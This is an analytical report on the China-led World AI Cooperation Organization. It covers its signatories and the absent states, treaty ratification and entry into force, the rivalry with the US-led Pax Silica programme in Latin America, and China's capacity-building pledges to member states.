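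It is also unclear whether such a threat would work. Pax Silica is non-binding, and an excluded country would mainly lose access to joint projects and investment opportunities. That could matter much more to a country that needs American chips than to one that mostly wants software. The China analyst Rui Ma, quoted in The Next Web, argued that the letter could hurt the United States more than it helped, because it would show the United States using supply chains as a weapon while China offered open technology. WAICO had meanwhile grown from 29 signatories to 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

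### Europe, Japan and South Korea

Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the first signatories of Pax Silica in December 2025. Britain and South Korea had already held the first two AI safety summits, and in 2023 Japan launched the G7's process for agreeing on principles for advanced AI. The three countries needed a new organization for training and access less than Zambia or Laos did, and they had more to lose from annoying Washington. This is probably enough to explain their absence, though it is inferred from their interests, and the three governments have not given this explanation themselves.

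The EU is a different case because it has its own binding AI law and is trying to depend less on foreign technology. The Next Web describes Brussels as building "a third position" between the two powers, with rules that favor products made in Europe and support for European computing, satellites and AI models. If that is right, the EU has reasons to stay out of WAICO that are unrelated to American pressure, and it might also resent a demand from Washington to choose sides. This is a journalist's interpretation of EU industrial policy, not an official response to WAICO.

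### India

India is the most important absentee among developing countries. It is the only one of the original five BRICS members that did not sign, and by far the most populous developing country that stayed away. According to India's World, the government sent a delegation to WAIC at the level of joint secretary, a senior civil-service rank well below minister. This allowed India to follow events but did not suggest that it was about to join.

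India's World attributes India's decision not to sign to worries about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, offers security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons. Neither explanation comes from the Indian government, but both fit its record. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash. It has repeatedly declined to endorse the Belt and Road Initiative in SCO declarations that the other members supported. India also joined Pax Silica in February 2026, although Kazakhstan's example shows that joining did not by itself prevent a country from signing.

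The Week's article argues that India, which wants to influence international rules on AI, could be isolated if its BRICS partners settle their positions in WAICO, where it has no seat. This worry seems somewhat overstated. WAICO cannot bind India, and a Chinese-led organization is less convincing as a voice for the developing world without India, which has more than 1.4 billion people.

Staying out of WAICO will not stop Indian companies from using Chinese AI, however. India's World reports that they already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these can cost a tenth as much to deploy as the leading American models. Some startups begin with American models and then switch. India has been slow to develop its own alternatives. The government allocated 20 billion rupees to AI for the fiscal year ending in March 2026 and spent 3.79 billion. Sameer Patil of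 the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns in the same article that depending on American or Chinese models is risky because foreign suppliers can cut off access overnight. On this view, India's problem is a shortage of domestic capacity, which it would not solve by joining WAICO or by staying out.

### Singapore and the Gulf states

Singapore and the richer Gulf states have money and technical expertise, so they need less of the basic help that WAICO promises. But they depend on American companies for the most advanced chips, which are sold under US export rules. In November 2025, the US government authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, subject to security conditions. A government waiting for another licence would think carefully before joining a Chinese-led AI body.

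Three of these states had also joined Pax Silica before the WAICO signing: Singapore in December 2025, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in January 2026. Oman has made no comparable investment in large data centers full of American chips. That may be why it felt freer to sign than its neighbors, although it also has a long tradition of keeping on good terms with rival powers.

### An Israeli argument for waiting

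*WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026), written for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, makes the most explicit case against joining. It concludes that Israel has no interest in becoming a member "at this stage". The institute advises on policy and does not speak for the Israeli government.

Vaknin gives two main reasons. WAICO is so new that nobody knows how it will operate. Membership could also cause friction with the United States and complicate Israel's place in the Western technology programmes it depends on for access to chips, computing power and research. Vaknin accepts that WAICO might offer attractive infrastructure, models and research partners, but thinks these benefits are too small to justify the strategic risk. Vaknin recommends that Israel instead work more closely with Pax Silica, keep track of WAICO's members and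 standards, and draw up a national policy on using foreign AI models.

The first reason is the weaker of the two. A new organization is uncertain, but its earliest members have the best chance to influence its procedures and working groups. A state that waits until WAICO has proved useful may find that others have already settled them. The second reason is much stronger for Israel, because a small country that relies heavily on American technology has a lot to lose. It would matter less to Lesotho or Cuba.

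Vaknin also addresses a precedent: in 2015 Israel joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another institution that China proposed and hosts. Vaknin replies that great-power rivalry was less intense then, and that infrastructure finance mattered less to security than AI does now. The bank's wider membership supports this. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Australia all became founding members despite American objections, as did India, Singapore and several Gulf states. Oman, one of those Gulf states, signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, but Israel and the seven founding members named above did not.

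Money is another possible explanation. The bank had capital to lend and contracts to award, and its members received voting shares, while WAICO has yet to show that it has a budget. If money explains the difference, some of the absent states could change their minds once WAICO has funds and projects. If fear of the United States explains it, they are more likely to watch what happens to Kazakhstan. If Kazakhstan stays in both WAICO and Pax Silica without penalty, other governments would have much less reason to heed Vaknin's warning about friction.

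## Later signatories, ratification and whether WAICO yet exists in law

By November 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, nine more than the 29 states that had signed on 16 July. News reports often call these states members. The RCC, for example, wrote the day after the ceremony that WAICO had 29 member states. Legally, a state becomes a member only once it has agreed to be bound by the agreement and the agreement is in force.

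### Signing, ratification, entry into force and accession

Signing a treaty usually shows that a government accepts the text and intends to consider joining. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides, but the treaty does not yet bind it.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. It often requires a parliament's approval. The government then sends a document to the depositary, the state or organization that keeps the treaty's records. The treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have consented. A state that never signed can usually consent in a single step, called accession.

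The dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* illustrate the differences. Australia signed on 29 June 2015 and ratified on 10 November, but the treaty did not bind it until 25 December. Azerbaijan signed the same day and ratified on 24 June 2016, when the treaty was already in force for others. Afghanistan acceded in October 2017 without ever having signed.

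### From 29 signatories to 38

Eight states signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names each state's representative.

| State | Date | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Dominica | 30 July | Martin Charles, ambassador to China |
| Brunei | 31 July | Pengiran Dato Shamhary, minister of transport and infocommunications |
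| Togo | 31 July | Cina Lawson, minister of digital transformation |
| Iran | 31 July | Abdolreza Rahmani Fazli, ambassador to China |
| Sudan | 31 July | Omer Mohamed Ahmed Siddig, ambassador to China |
| Vietnam | 31 July | Hoang Van Tuan, chargé d'affaires (acting head of the embassy) |
| Georgia | 31 July | Paata Kalandadze, ambassador to China |
| Tanzania | 31 July | Khamis Omar Suleiman, ambassador to China |

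Only two of the eight sent ministers. This makes no legal difference, because an ambassador's signature is equally valid if the government has authorized it.

Dominica, an island state of about 70,000 people in the eastern Caribbean, is easy to confuse with the Dominican Republic, which has more than 11 million people and has not been reported as a signatory. Fudan University calls Charles the "Dominican Ambassador", which could refer to either country because English uses "Dominican" for both. China Central Television used the Chinese name for Dominica (多米尼克), which differs from the Dominican Republic's.

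These signatures brought the total to 37. According to 曹 and 孙, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the figure as 38 on 9 November without naming the additional state. The fullest published list, SESEC's, includes only 37, so it is unclear which state was the 38th.

With Iran's later signature, nine of the SCO's ten members and seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement. India is the only SCO member that has not. Brunei and Vietnam also signed later, raising the number of ASEAN signatories from five to seven of the group's eleven members.

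SESEC also reports an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 states cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That is somewhat generous, since they have about 3.3 billion people, or two-fifths of the world's population. The eight late signers have only about a tenth of those people.

### Why China calls the late signers founding members

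Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that signing made the 29 states founding members. Guo later called all 38 signatories founding members. China therefore seems to count any state that signs the agreement as a founding member, whether or not it signed at the ceremony.

The most likely explanation is that the agreement stayed open for signature after 16 July, and that every state that signs while it is open counts as a founder. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank used this arrangement. Fifty states signed its treaty at the ceremony in June 2015, seven more signed by the end of that year, and the bank treated all 57 as prospective founding members. Each founding member received 600 extra votes. The published summaries of the WAICO agreement mention no such privilege and no closing date for signatures.

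States that join later would normally do so by accession. SESEC reports that any state can join WAICO, but that leaves open whether a state can simply send in its consent or needs the Council's approval first. This matters for a body that presents itself as open to all, because a vote on admission would let existing members keep a state out.

SESEC describes the eight late signers as "acceding", which would mean they had already consented to be bound. Fudan University's account shows they signed, so they probably still have to ratify, as the first 29 do. Ratification can take years. Brazil signed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's treaty in June 2015 but did not become a member until November 2020.

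### Georgia and Vietnam

The Chinese accounts give no reasons for Georgia's or Vietnam's decision, and neither government appears to have explained its decision publicly. Their other commitments suggest some possible reasons.

Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists that signature but no Georgian ratification, although the EU ratified in May 2026. Georgia could ratify both the convention and the WAICO agreement without an obvious conflict, since only the convention seems to make demands on national law.

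Even so, Georgia's signature on the WAICO agreement fits a change in its foreign policy. Georgia formed a strategic partnership with China in 2023, and in November 2024 its government suspended talks on joining the EU until the end of 2028. Russia's presence in WAICO probably did not attract Georgia, which broke off diplomatic relations with Russia after their 2008 war and has not restored them.

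Vietnam, like Malaysia, has a maritime dispute with China. In 2023 it raised its relations with the United States to the highest level it offers, the same level as its relations with China. Joining a Chinese-led body would be consistent with this policy of close relations with both countries. Vietnam also has its own AI law, in effect since March 2026, so it needs less help writing one than many signatories do.

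Vietnam was the only one of the eight to sign through a chargé d'affaires. This could be a sign of caution, but the ambassador may just have been away. The two-week delay may mean that Vietnam was hesitating in mid-July or that it had not finished its approval procedure.

### China's ratification

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, 113 days after the signing. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the session puts attendance at 154 members, enough for a quorum, but does not give the vote count.

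The vote attracted little attention of its own. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions it alongside new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, and a revised water law. The committee very rarely rejects the leadership's proposals, so approval was almost certain after Xi had announced WAICO in person.

Three days later, at the foreign ministry's regular press conference, Guo answered a question about the decision. According to 曹 and 孙, he said that China, as the organization's initiator and host, had been the first to ratify, and that this showed its sincerity and firm commitment to establishing WAICO. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reported that China was the first country to ratify.

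China's ratification matters more than most because WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai. Other governments would have had little reason to ratify if China had not. But China's ratification binds only China and does not make the other 37 signatories members.

### Russia's acceptance, and the states still to act

Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a government decree to "accept" the agreement, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. The government had approved signing the agreement in an earlier order, published on 17 July, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

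The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, used 批准, the usual Chinese word for ratifying a treaty, in its headline, but quoted the decree as accepting the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can consent to a treaty by accepting it instead of ratifying it, if the treaty allows this. The main difference is in domestic procedure, since acceptance often does not need a vote in parliament.

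Russia's choice of procedure is also indirect evidence that WAICO cannot change its members' laws. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty on joining an international organization if the treaty hands over some of Russia's powers or makes the organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government, which has the full text of the WAICO agreement, accepted it by decree, so its lawyers presumably concluded that the agreement does neither.

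The decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. This suggests that China is the depositary, which would be normal for the host. Russia's consent takes effect internationally only through that notice, and neither Vesti nor Sputnik gives a date for the notice.

By early December, no signatory, including Brazil and Kazakhstan, was publicly known to have ratified the agreement. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister of management and innovation in public services, to the July ceremony, according to a photograph caption in Brasil de Fato. Brazil's constitution gives Congress the final say on treaties that impose serious burdens on the country, and in practice Congress votes on most treaties that create international organizations.

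### Is the agreement in force?

WAICO probably does not yet exist in law. The official summaries, the Chinese legislature's decision and the reports of the Russian decree do not give the number of ratifications the agreement requires. If a treaty sets no number, the Vienna Convention's default rule requires every state that negotiated it to consent before it takes effect. Governments nearly always choose a lower threshold, because otherwise a single slow parliament could hold up everyone else.

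Founding treaties set widely different thresholds for entry into force. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank needed ratification by ten signatories that together held at least half of its initial capital. The International Solar Alliance needed 15 ratifications and took about a year to get them. Two would be an unusually low threshold for an organization with 38 signatories, so the consent of China and Russia alone is unlikely to bring the agreement into force.

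Official statements also suggest that WAICO does not yet exist in law. On 9 November Guo said China would still have to work to make WAICO an operating body. Neither government has since announced that the agreement is in force. In its first report, on the night of the signing, Xinhua wrote that WAICO "will be" an intergovernmental organization, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that it "is" one. Xinhua's wording was more accurate in law and very likely still is.

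### What can happen before entry into force

While they wait for a treaty to take effect, signatories can set up a preparatory committee, draft rules of procedure and choose a future head. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's founders picked Jin Liqun as president-designate in August 2015, four months before their treaty took effect. Some treaties also allow provisional application, in which states follow part or all of the text before it formally binds them.

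One precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It has never entered into force, yet its preparatory commission in Vienna has a permanent staff and operates a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. WAICO could similarly become quite active before its agreement enters into force, if China or other signatories paid for the work.

Until the agreement enters into force, the Council would be unable to admit observers or require members to pay contributions. The Secretariat could not rely on the agreement to sign contracts in WAICO's name, and its staff could not claim any immunities that the agreement gives them. The signatories could lift these limits by agreeing to apply the relevant clauses early. Even if they did not, China could rent an office in Shanghai and hire people under Chinese law.

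By early December, no one had publicly announced a secretary-general, a staff, an office address or a date for the first Council meeting. Guo's remarks in November, as 曹 and 孙 report them, included no timetable. Until the agreement takes effect, any training China offers the signatories will legally be Chinese aid, even if it carries WAICO's name.

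## Latin America between Pax Silica and WAICO

Five states in Latin America and the Caribbean have joined Pax Silica, the US-led programme on AI and its supply chains. Another five have signed the WAICO agreement, and no state in the region is known to have done both. *Pax Silica vs WAICO* (de La Espriella, 2026), published in the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa, described the rivalry as a cold war over AI. That would mean that governments have to pick a side, but the membership lists alone are not enough evidence for this.

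### What Pax Silica is

Seven countries launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 by signing a short declaration. They were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The programme's architect is Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the source of the silicon in computer chips.

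The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the Lithuanian government has published in full, covers nearly everything that AI depends on, from energy and refined minerals to chips, data centers and the most advanced models. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" on particular suppliers and to protect their industries from dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. They also consider it important to cooperate on keeping sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure free of "undue access, influence, or control". The text does not mention China, but the United States has often made these complaints about China.

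The commitments are weak. Signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but accept no deadlines, payments or penalties. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an analysis for the think tank ORF America, Bean still considers the programme the best-placed group of its kind, but acknowledges criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States.

### What a partner gains

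The main benefit on offer is access to technology. Signatories promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and the declaration does not reserve any model for anyone. AthenaLab's *Conscious Dependence*, a Chilean analysis, goes beyond the text when it describes the alliance as reserving access to frontier models for its members.

Even so, governments have some reason to worry about access. India's World reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government that saw this might join Pax Silica to reduce the risk of losing access, even without a written guarantee.

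In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

Panama's project shows the same problem on a smaller scale. In June Helberg cited a $50 million aid package to give Panama an AI logistics platform, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). The platform would check cargo manifests and customs declarations, flag risky shipments and speed up the rest, which could be valuable to a country that earns part of its income from its canal. But when the department invited applications in August, $50 million was the maximum for a single award, and that sum also covered possible expansion to other countries. The public listing gave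 the programme's total funding as $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm any award, though it cautions that this does not prove there was none.

### Who belongs

Pax Silica grew quickly in the summer of 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that nine new parties joined at a Washington summit on 25 June, bringing the total to 24. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the European Union was one of them. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), and Paraguay became the 26th on 23 October.

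Four other Latin American states joined Pax Silica around the June summit. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) named Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama among the expected newcomers, along with Kazakhstan. According to AthenaLab, Chile's ambassador in Washington signed on 26 June. *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar la inteligencia artificial* (Rodríguez, 2026) reported Panama's accession the same day.

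It is unclear whether El Salvador has joined Pax Silica. *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color, listed it as a new member, but the other reports do not. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named 21 members. Adding Chile and Panama makes 23, so the 24th member in the official total could be El Salvador or another country. EFE may have confused the Pax Silica declaration with the looser AI Opportunity Statement, which governments endorsed at the same summit.

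The table covers the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC), with which China plans to open an AI cooperation center.

| Position in early December 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica: 5 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama, Paraguay |
| WAICO agreement signed: 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Both | None known |
| Unclear: 1 | El Salvador (possibly in Pax Silica) |
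| Neither, as far as is known: 22 | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Bolivia, Colombia, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Grenada, Guatemala, Guyana, Haiti, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Peru, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |

WAICO's unidentified 38th signatory could also be in the region, which would change the table slightly.

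WAICO's five Latin American signatories have nearly two-fifths of the region's people, and Brazil alone has almost a third. The region's five Pax Silica members have about an eighth.

Mexico's absence from Pax Silica is the most surprising, because its factories are closely tied to the US economy. Bean reports that critics have faulted Pax Silica for leaving out Mexico and Canada. It is unclear whether Mexico declined an invitation from Washington or never received one.

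None of the Latin American members signed Pax Silica's next document, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The ten signatories, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, proposed five working groups on subjects including supply chains, secure industrial hubs and AI adoption. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese newspaper commentary, called the result an "exclusive small circle". The phrase is a poor description of a programme with 26 signatories, but it fits the November meeting better. If the working groups end up making the main decisions, Argentina and Panama will want to know whether they can join.

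### Brazil

Brazil signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, although it would be an obvious recruit for Pax Silica. It is a large democracy with its own AI researchers, and its reserves of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, are second only to China's. Its decision is therefore the hardest to explain by hostility to the United States or by weakness.

Esther Dweck attended the ceremony for Brazil. Her ministry is responsible for the federal government's digital services, including the gov.br platform, through which Brazilians file documents and prove their identity. Her attendance suggests that the government was interested in using AI in public administration, where cheap models that a ministry can run on its own computers would be useful. Brazil already had a national AI plan, announced in 2024, with about 23 billion reais of planned investment over four years. It therefore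 needs WAICO's basic training less than Nicaragua does, and may care more about research partners and a say in technical standards.

Brazil had also argued for this kind of body before. At the BRICS summit it hosted in July 2025, the group's leaders issued a statement on AI governance that stressed national sovereignty, access for developing countries and a central role for the UN. The WAICO agreement has much the same themes, according to its official summaries. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government could therefore sign it without changing its policy.

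Brazil's strained relations with Washington probably made signing easier. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly to protest the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and the United States opened a trade investigation covering Brazil's digital trade and electronic payments. Washington removed the extra duties on coffee, beef and some other foods that November, but the dispute had given Brazil a good reason to want other partners.

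Brazil still worked with the United States and its allies. In February 2026 it sent a delegation to a US-convened meeting on critical minerals, S&P Global reported. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists Brazil as one of five partner countries that France included in AI discussions during its G7 presidency. The US government's development bank has agreed to lend hundreds of millions of dollars to Serra Verde, a Brazilian rare-earth mine. Brazil can evidently sell minerals to American buyers without belonging to Pax Silica.

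It is unclear how much opposition the decision met inside Brazil. Critics could argue, for example, that it risks making Brazil dependent on Chinese suppliers and associates it with governments such as Cuba's and Nicaragua's. They would have a chance to do so in Congress, which probably has to approve the agreement. The president sends a treaty to the Chamber of Deputies, and if the chamber approves it, the Senate votes. Even if both approve it, the president can choose not to ratify it.

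No such approval is publicly known. The Congress that Brazilians elected in October 2026 takes office in February 2027, a month after the next presidential term begins. The politicians in office then will probably decide whether Brazil becomes a full member. Until they do, Brazil could still withdraw quietly by not ratifying the agreement.

### Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Dominica

Venezuela signed the agreement in July 2026, when its government had much more to lose by offending the United States than it had a year earlier. At that time, President Nicolás Maduro relied on China and Russia for support, and signing would have been unremarkable. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026 and took him to New York to face trial. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over as acting president, opened the oil industry further to foreign companies and began to repair relations with Washington.

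Venezuelan diplomats may have signed the agreement to continue an old policy, or to show that they still had one of their own. China was also a major creditor, and signing was an easy courtesy. Venezuela signed even though Washington had more influence over it than over almost any other government in the region. US officials either did not object or did not yet think the organization important enough to make an issue of it. This is some evidence that the United States was not yet making countries choose between the two frameworks in July.

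Pax Silica was never a realistic alternative to WAICO for Cuba, because the US embargo already keeps it from buying most American technology. Nicaragua is under US sanctions and has had a free-trade agreement with China since 2024. Dominica, by contrast, is a small democracy that has received Chinese aid since it established relations with Beijing in 2004. Free training could help its tiny civil service considerably, and the country has no chip industry or large mines to offer Pax Silica.

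### Argentina

Argentina resembles Brazil in many ways but, unlike Brazil, joined Pax Silica. It did so as a supplier of critical minerals and energy, according to Canal-AR's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica*. It has some of the world's largest lithium deposits and copper that it has barely begun to mine. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that favors closer ties, puts Argentina's mining exports at a record $6.04 billion in 2025 and says they could exceed $25 billion a year within a decade. Foreign investment would have to pay for much of that growth.

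Argentina was open to American investors before it joined Pax Silica. It had signed a minerals agreement with the United States in February 2026, at a meeting that Brazil also attended. Its president, Javier Milei, had turned down BRICS membership at the end of 2023, and the US Treasury had supported the Argentine currency with a $20 billion credit line in 2025. Joining Pax Silica confirmed an alignment with the United States that Milei had chosen well before WAICO existed.

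The contrast with Brazil suggests that politics explains the split better than resources do. Both countries have minerals that chipmakers want, and both would benefit from cheap AI models. In the summer of 2026 Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay all had right-leaning presidents on good terms with Trump, while Brazil, Cuba and Nicaragua had governments on the left. If politics does explain the split, an election could move a country from one framework to the other, since neither is very hard to leave.

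Latin American members of Pax Silica still do business with China, which buys more than a third of Chile's exports and remains one of Argentina's largest trading partners.

### Does a government have to choose?

No published rule requires countries to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. The Pax Silica declaration contains no clause on membership of other bodies, and Chinese officials have said that WAICO's members may work freely with third parties. Kazakhstan takes part in both and is not known to have lost its place in either.

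The State Department's draft letter would change this if Washington adopted it, but it came too late to explain the split in Latin America. Of the ten countries in the region known to have joined either group, only Paraguay did so after the letter became public in August. The region's other four Pax Silica members joined before there was a WAICO agreement to sign.

Paraguay recognizes Taiwan instead of the People's Republic of China, so it could hardly join WAICO, which China founded and hosts. The same is true of Guatemala, Belize, Haiti and three small Caribbean states, none of which belongs to Pax Silica or WAICO.

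Paraguay's case also shows how the two frameworks differ in what they ask of countries. According to Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026), Paraguay and the United States agreed to explore using Paraguayan minerals and hydroelectric power for AI infrastructure, but named no projects, companies or sums. Pax Silica mostly seeks minerals and energy, plus cooperation on supply security. WAICO mostly offers training, research ties and access to models, and so far seems to ask for little in return. A country could therefore sell lithium to American buyers and also send civil servants to courses in Shanghai.

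The conflict is sharper over infrastructure. Pax Silica's signatories want "trusted information networks", including data centers and fiber-optic cables, and hope to work together on technologies that include AI models. If WAICO helped a member find a Chinese supplier for a government data center, American officials would very likely object, regardless of what the two texts allow. It is less clear whether they would object if a health ministry downloaded a Chinese model and ran it on its own machines. Governments may therefore face the choice between Pax Silica and WAICO one contract at a time, and Mexico or Peru could face it as easily as Brazil.

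Latin American governments are also working with each other. Twenty countries agreed on a regional AI roadmap on 25 and 26 June, while others were joining Pax Silica in Washington, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. In December the UN's economic commission for the region held a ministerial conference to help Latin America capture more of the value AI creates, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). Neither effort can supply chips or much money, but twice as many countries agreed on the roadmap as have joined Pax Silica and WAICO combined.

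The region is divided, but most of its governments have not had to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. The pressure to choose falls mainly on the five already in Pax Silica. If Washington adopted the draft letter's rule, they would risk their place by signing the WAICO agreement. Under that rule, Brazil would lose nothing it now has, but it might have to abandon WAICO if it later wanted to join Pax Silica.

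## What China offers member states

WAICO has no known budget, so for now its members can expect only what China and Chinese companies choose to provide. Most of that falls under capacity building, which Chinese officials put first among the organization's priorities.

Developing countries are far behind in AI. 王 (2026), in *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单*, cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 87% of AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture funding. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data center capacity. The World Bank did not class China as high-income in 2025, so Chinese models probably make up most of the remaining 13%, which leaves very few from other developing countries.

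### The parts of capacity building

A country that wants to use AI well needs trained people, computing power, models, data that reflect local conditions, and workable laws and standards. China has promised something in each of these areas.

| Part | Promise | Who would provide it | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 places over five years | Chinese government | None |
| Computing power | Wider access to computing services | Chinese ministries, by means not yet public | None for other countries |
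| Models | Support for open-source release | Chinese companies | None; the companies bear the cost |
| Data | Better supply of high-quality data | Chinese ministries, by means not yet public | None |
| Law and standards | Joint work on rules and standards | Chinese ministries and, later, WAICO | None |

Training is the only offer with a number attached. Computing power is likely to cost the most, since it requires specialized chips, buildings and steady electricity, but the promises about it are vague. The big computing investment announced at WAIC was for Shanghai, the host city. China Unicom, a state-owned operator, will put more than 25 billion yuan (about $3.7 billion) into computing infrastructure there, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

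Data is hard to supply from abroad. A model trained on little Sesotho, the main language of Lesotho, needs local text and recordings before a clinic there could rely on it, and people in Lesotho have to collect them. China could pay for that work or teach people to do it, but it has not publicly offered Lesotho either.

China seems to offer help with law mainly through courses. Laos's technology minister, quoted in an article on the China Daily website, described algorithmic discrimination, data leaks and technical barriers as serious problems for smaller countries. A government with those worries would benefit from advisers who could help draft a law, but China has not publicly offered any.

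The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) also counts connectivity among the foundations of AI. A rural clinic with no reliable internet cannot use an online model, however cheap it is. Chinese lenders and companies have built telecoms networks in many developing countries, but WAICO's published priorities do not include such networks.

### Xi's three pledges

Xi made China's most specific promises on 17 July 2026, in the WAIC speech that state media published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026). Over the next five years, he said, China would:

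- provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes;
- develop AI application centers with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, CELAC, the SCO and BRICS;
- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI and shares its name with a sea goddess.

He did not say how much any of this would cost.

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, which Xi offered to developing countries in general. If the more than 130 members of the G77 shared them equally, each country would get fewer than eight a year. If only the 37 signatories other than China shared them, each would get 27 a year, or 135 over the five years.

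Vaknin's INSS paper describes the pledge as training 5,000 AI experts, but this overstates it, because Xi promised only places, and attending a seminar does not make someone an expert. Courses that China was already running suggest what a place might involve. CGAIG (2026), a research center at Fudan University, describes a two-week course in Shanghai in April for 21 people from 12 developing countries. The World Internet Conference (2026), an organization based in Beijing, held a course on AI and cybersecurity in Hong Kong that month for nearly 40 people, some of them from China. China would need 25 to 48 courses of these sizes a year to fill 1,000 places.

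China can easily do that. In 2024 it promised African countries 60,000 training places over three years, across all subjects. Twenty-seven trained officials a year could still make a real difference to a government the size of Lesotho's, if they stayed in public service, but the effect would be hard to notice in Indonesia or Brazil.

### Do countries have to join WAICO to benefit?

Xi did not make any of the three pledges conditional on WAICO membership. The six regional groups together have about 120 members, more than 80 of which have not signed the WAICO agreement. India is in two of the groups, and Argentina and Chile, which chose Pax Silica, are in CELAC. Serbia and Georgia signed the agreement but belong to none of the six groups.

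The clearest example is Djibouti, which is not among the 37 known signatories. Xinhua reported that China formally gave Djibouti a second version of MAZU during WAIC. According to 王, dockworkers at one of the country's ports now get up to 24 hours' warning of extreme weather through text messages and electronic signs.

A government could therefore receive most of what China has promised without joining anything. Membership might still bring priority for places, or a say in which courses WAICO runs. Chinese officials also present membership and capacity building together. On 26 October, when a reporter asked about capacity building, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied in part by inviting more countries to join WAICO, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). But his invitation did not make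 membership a condition of receiving help, and so far the offer gives governments more reason to stay friendly with China than to ratify the agreement.

### What China has delivered since July

There is little evidence that China has delivered what it pledged. The handover to Djibouti is the most concrete case, but it took place in the same week as the pledge, and the phrase "second version" implies that the project was older. Four days after Xi's speech, the World Internet Conference opened a course in Xi'an on AI and digital trade for officials and industry leaders from developing countries. The organizers did not say that it counted towards the 5,000 places. By early December, China had not announced how many places it had filled, and none of the six regional centers was publicly known to have opened under the pledge.

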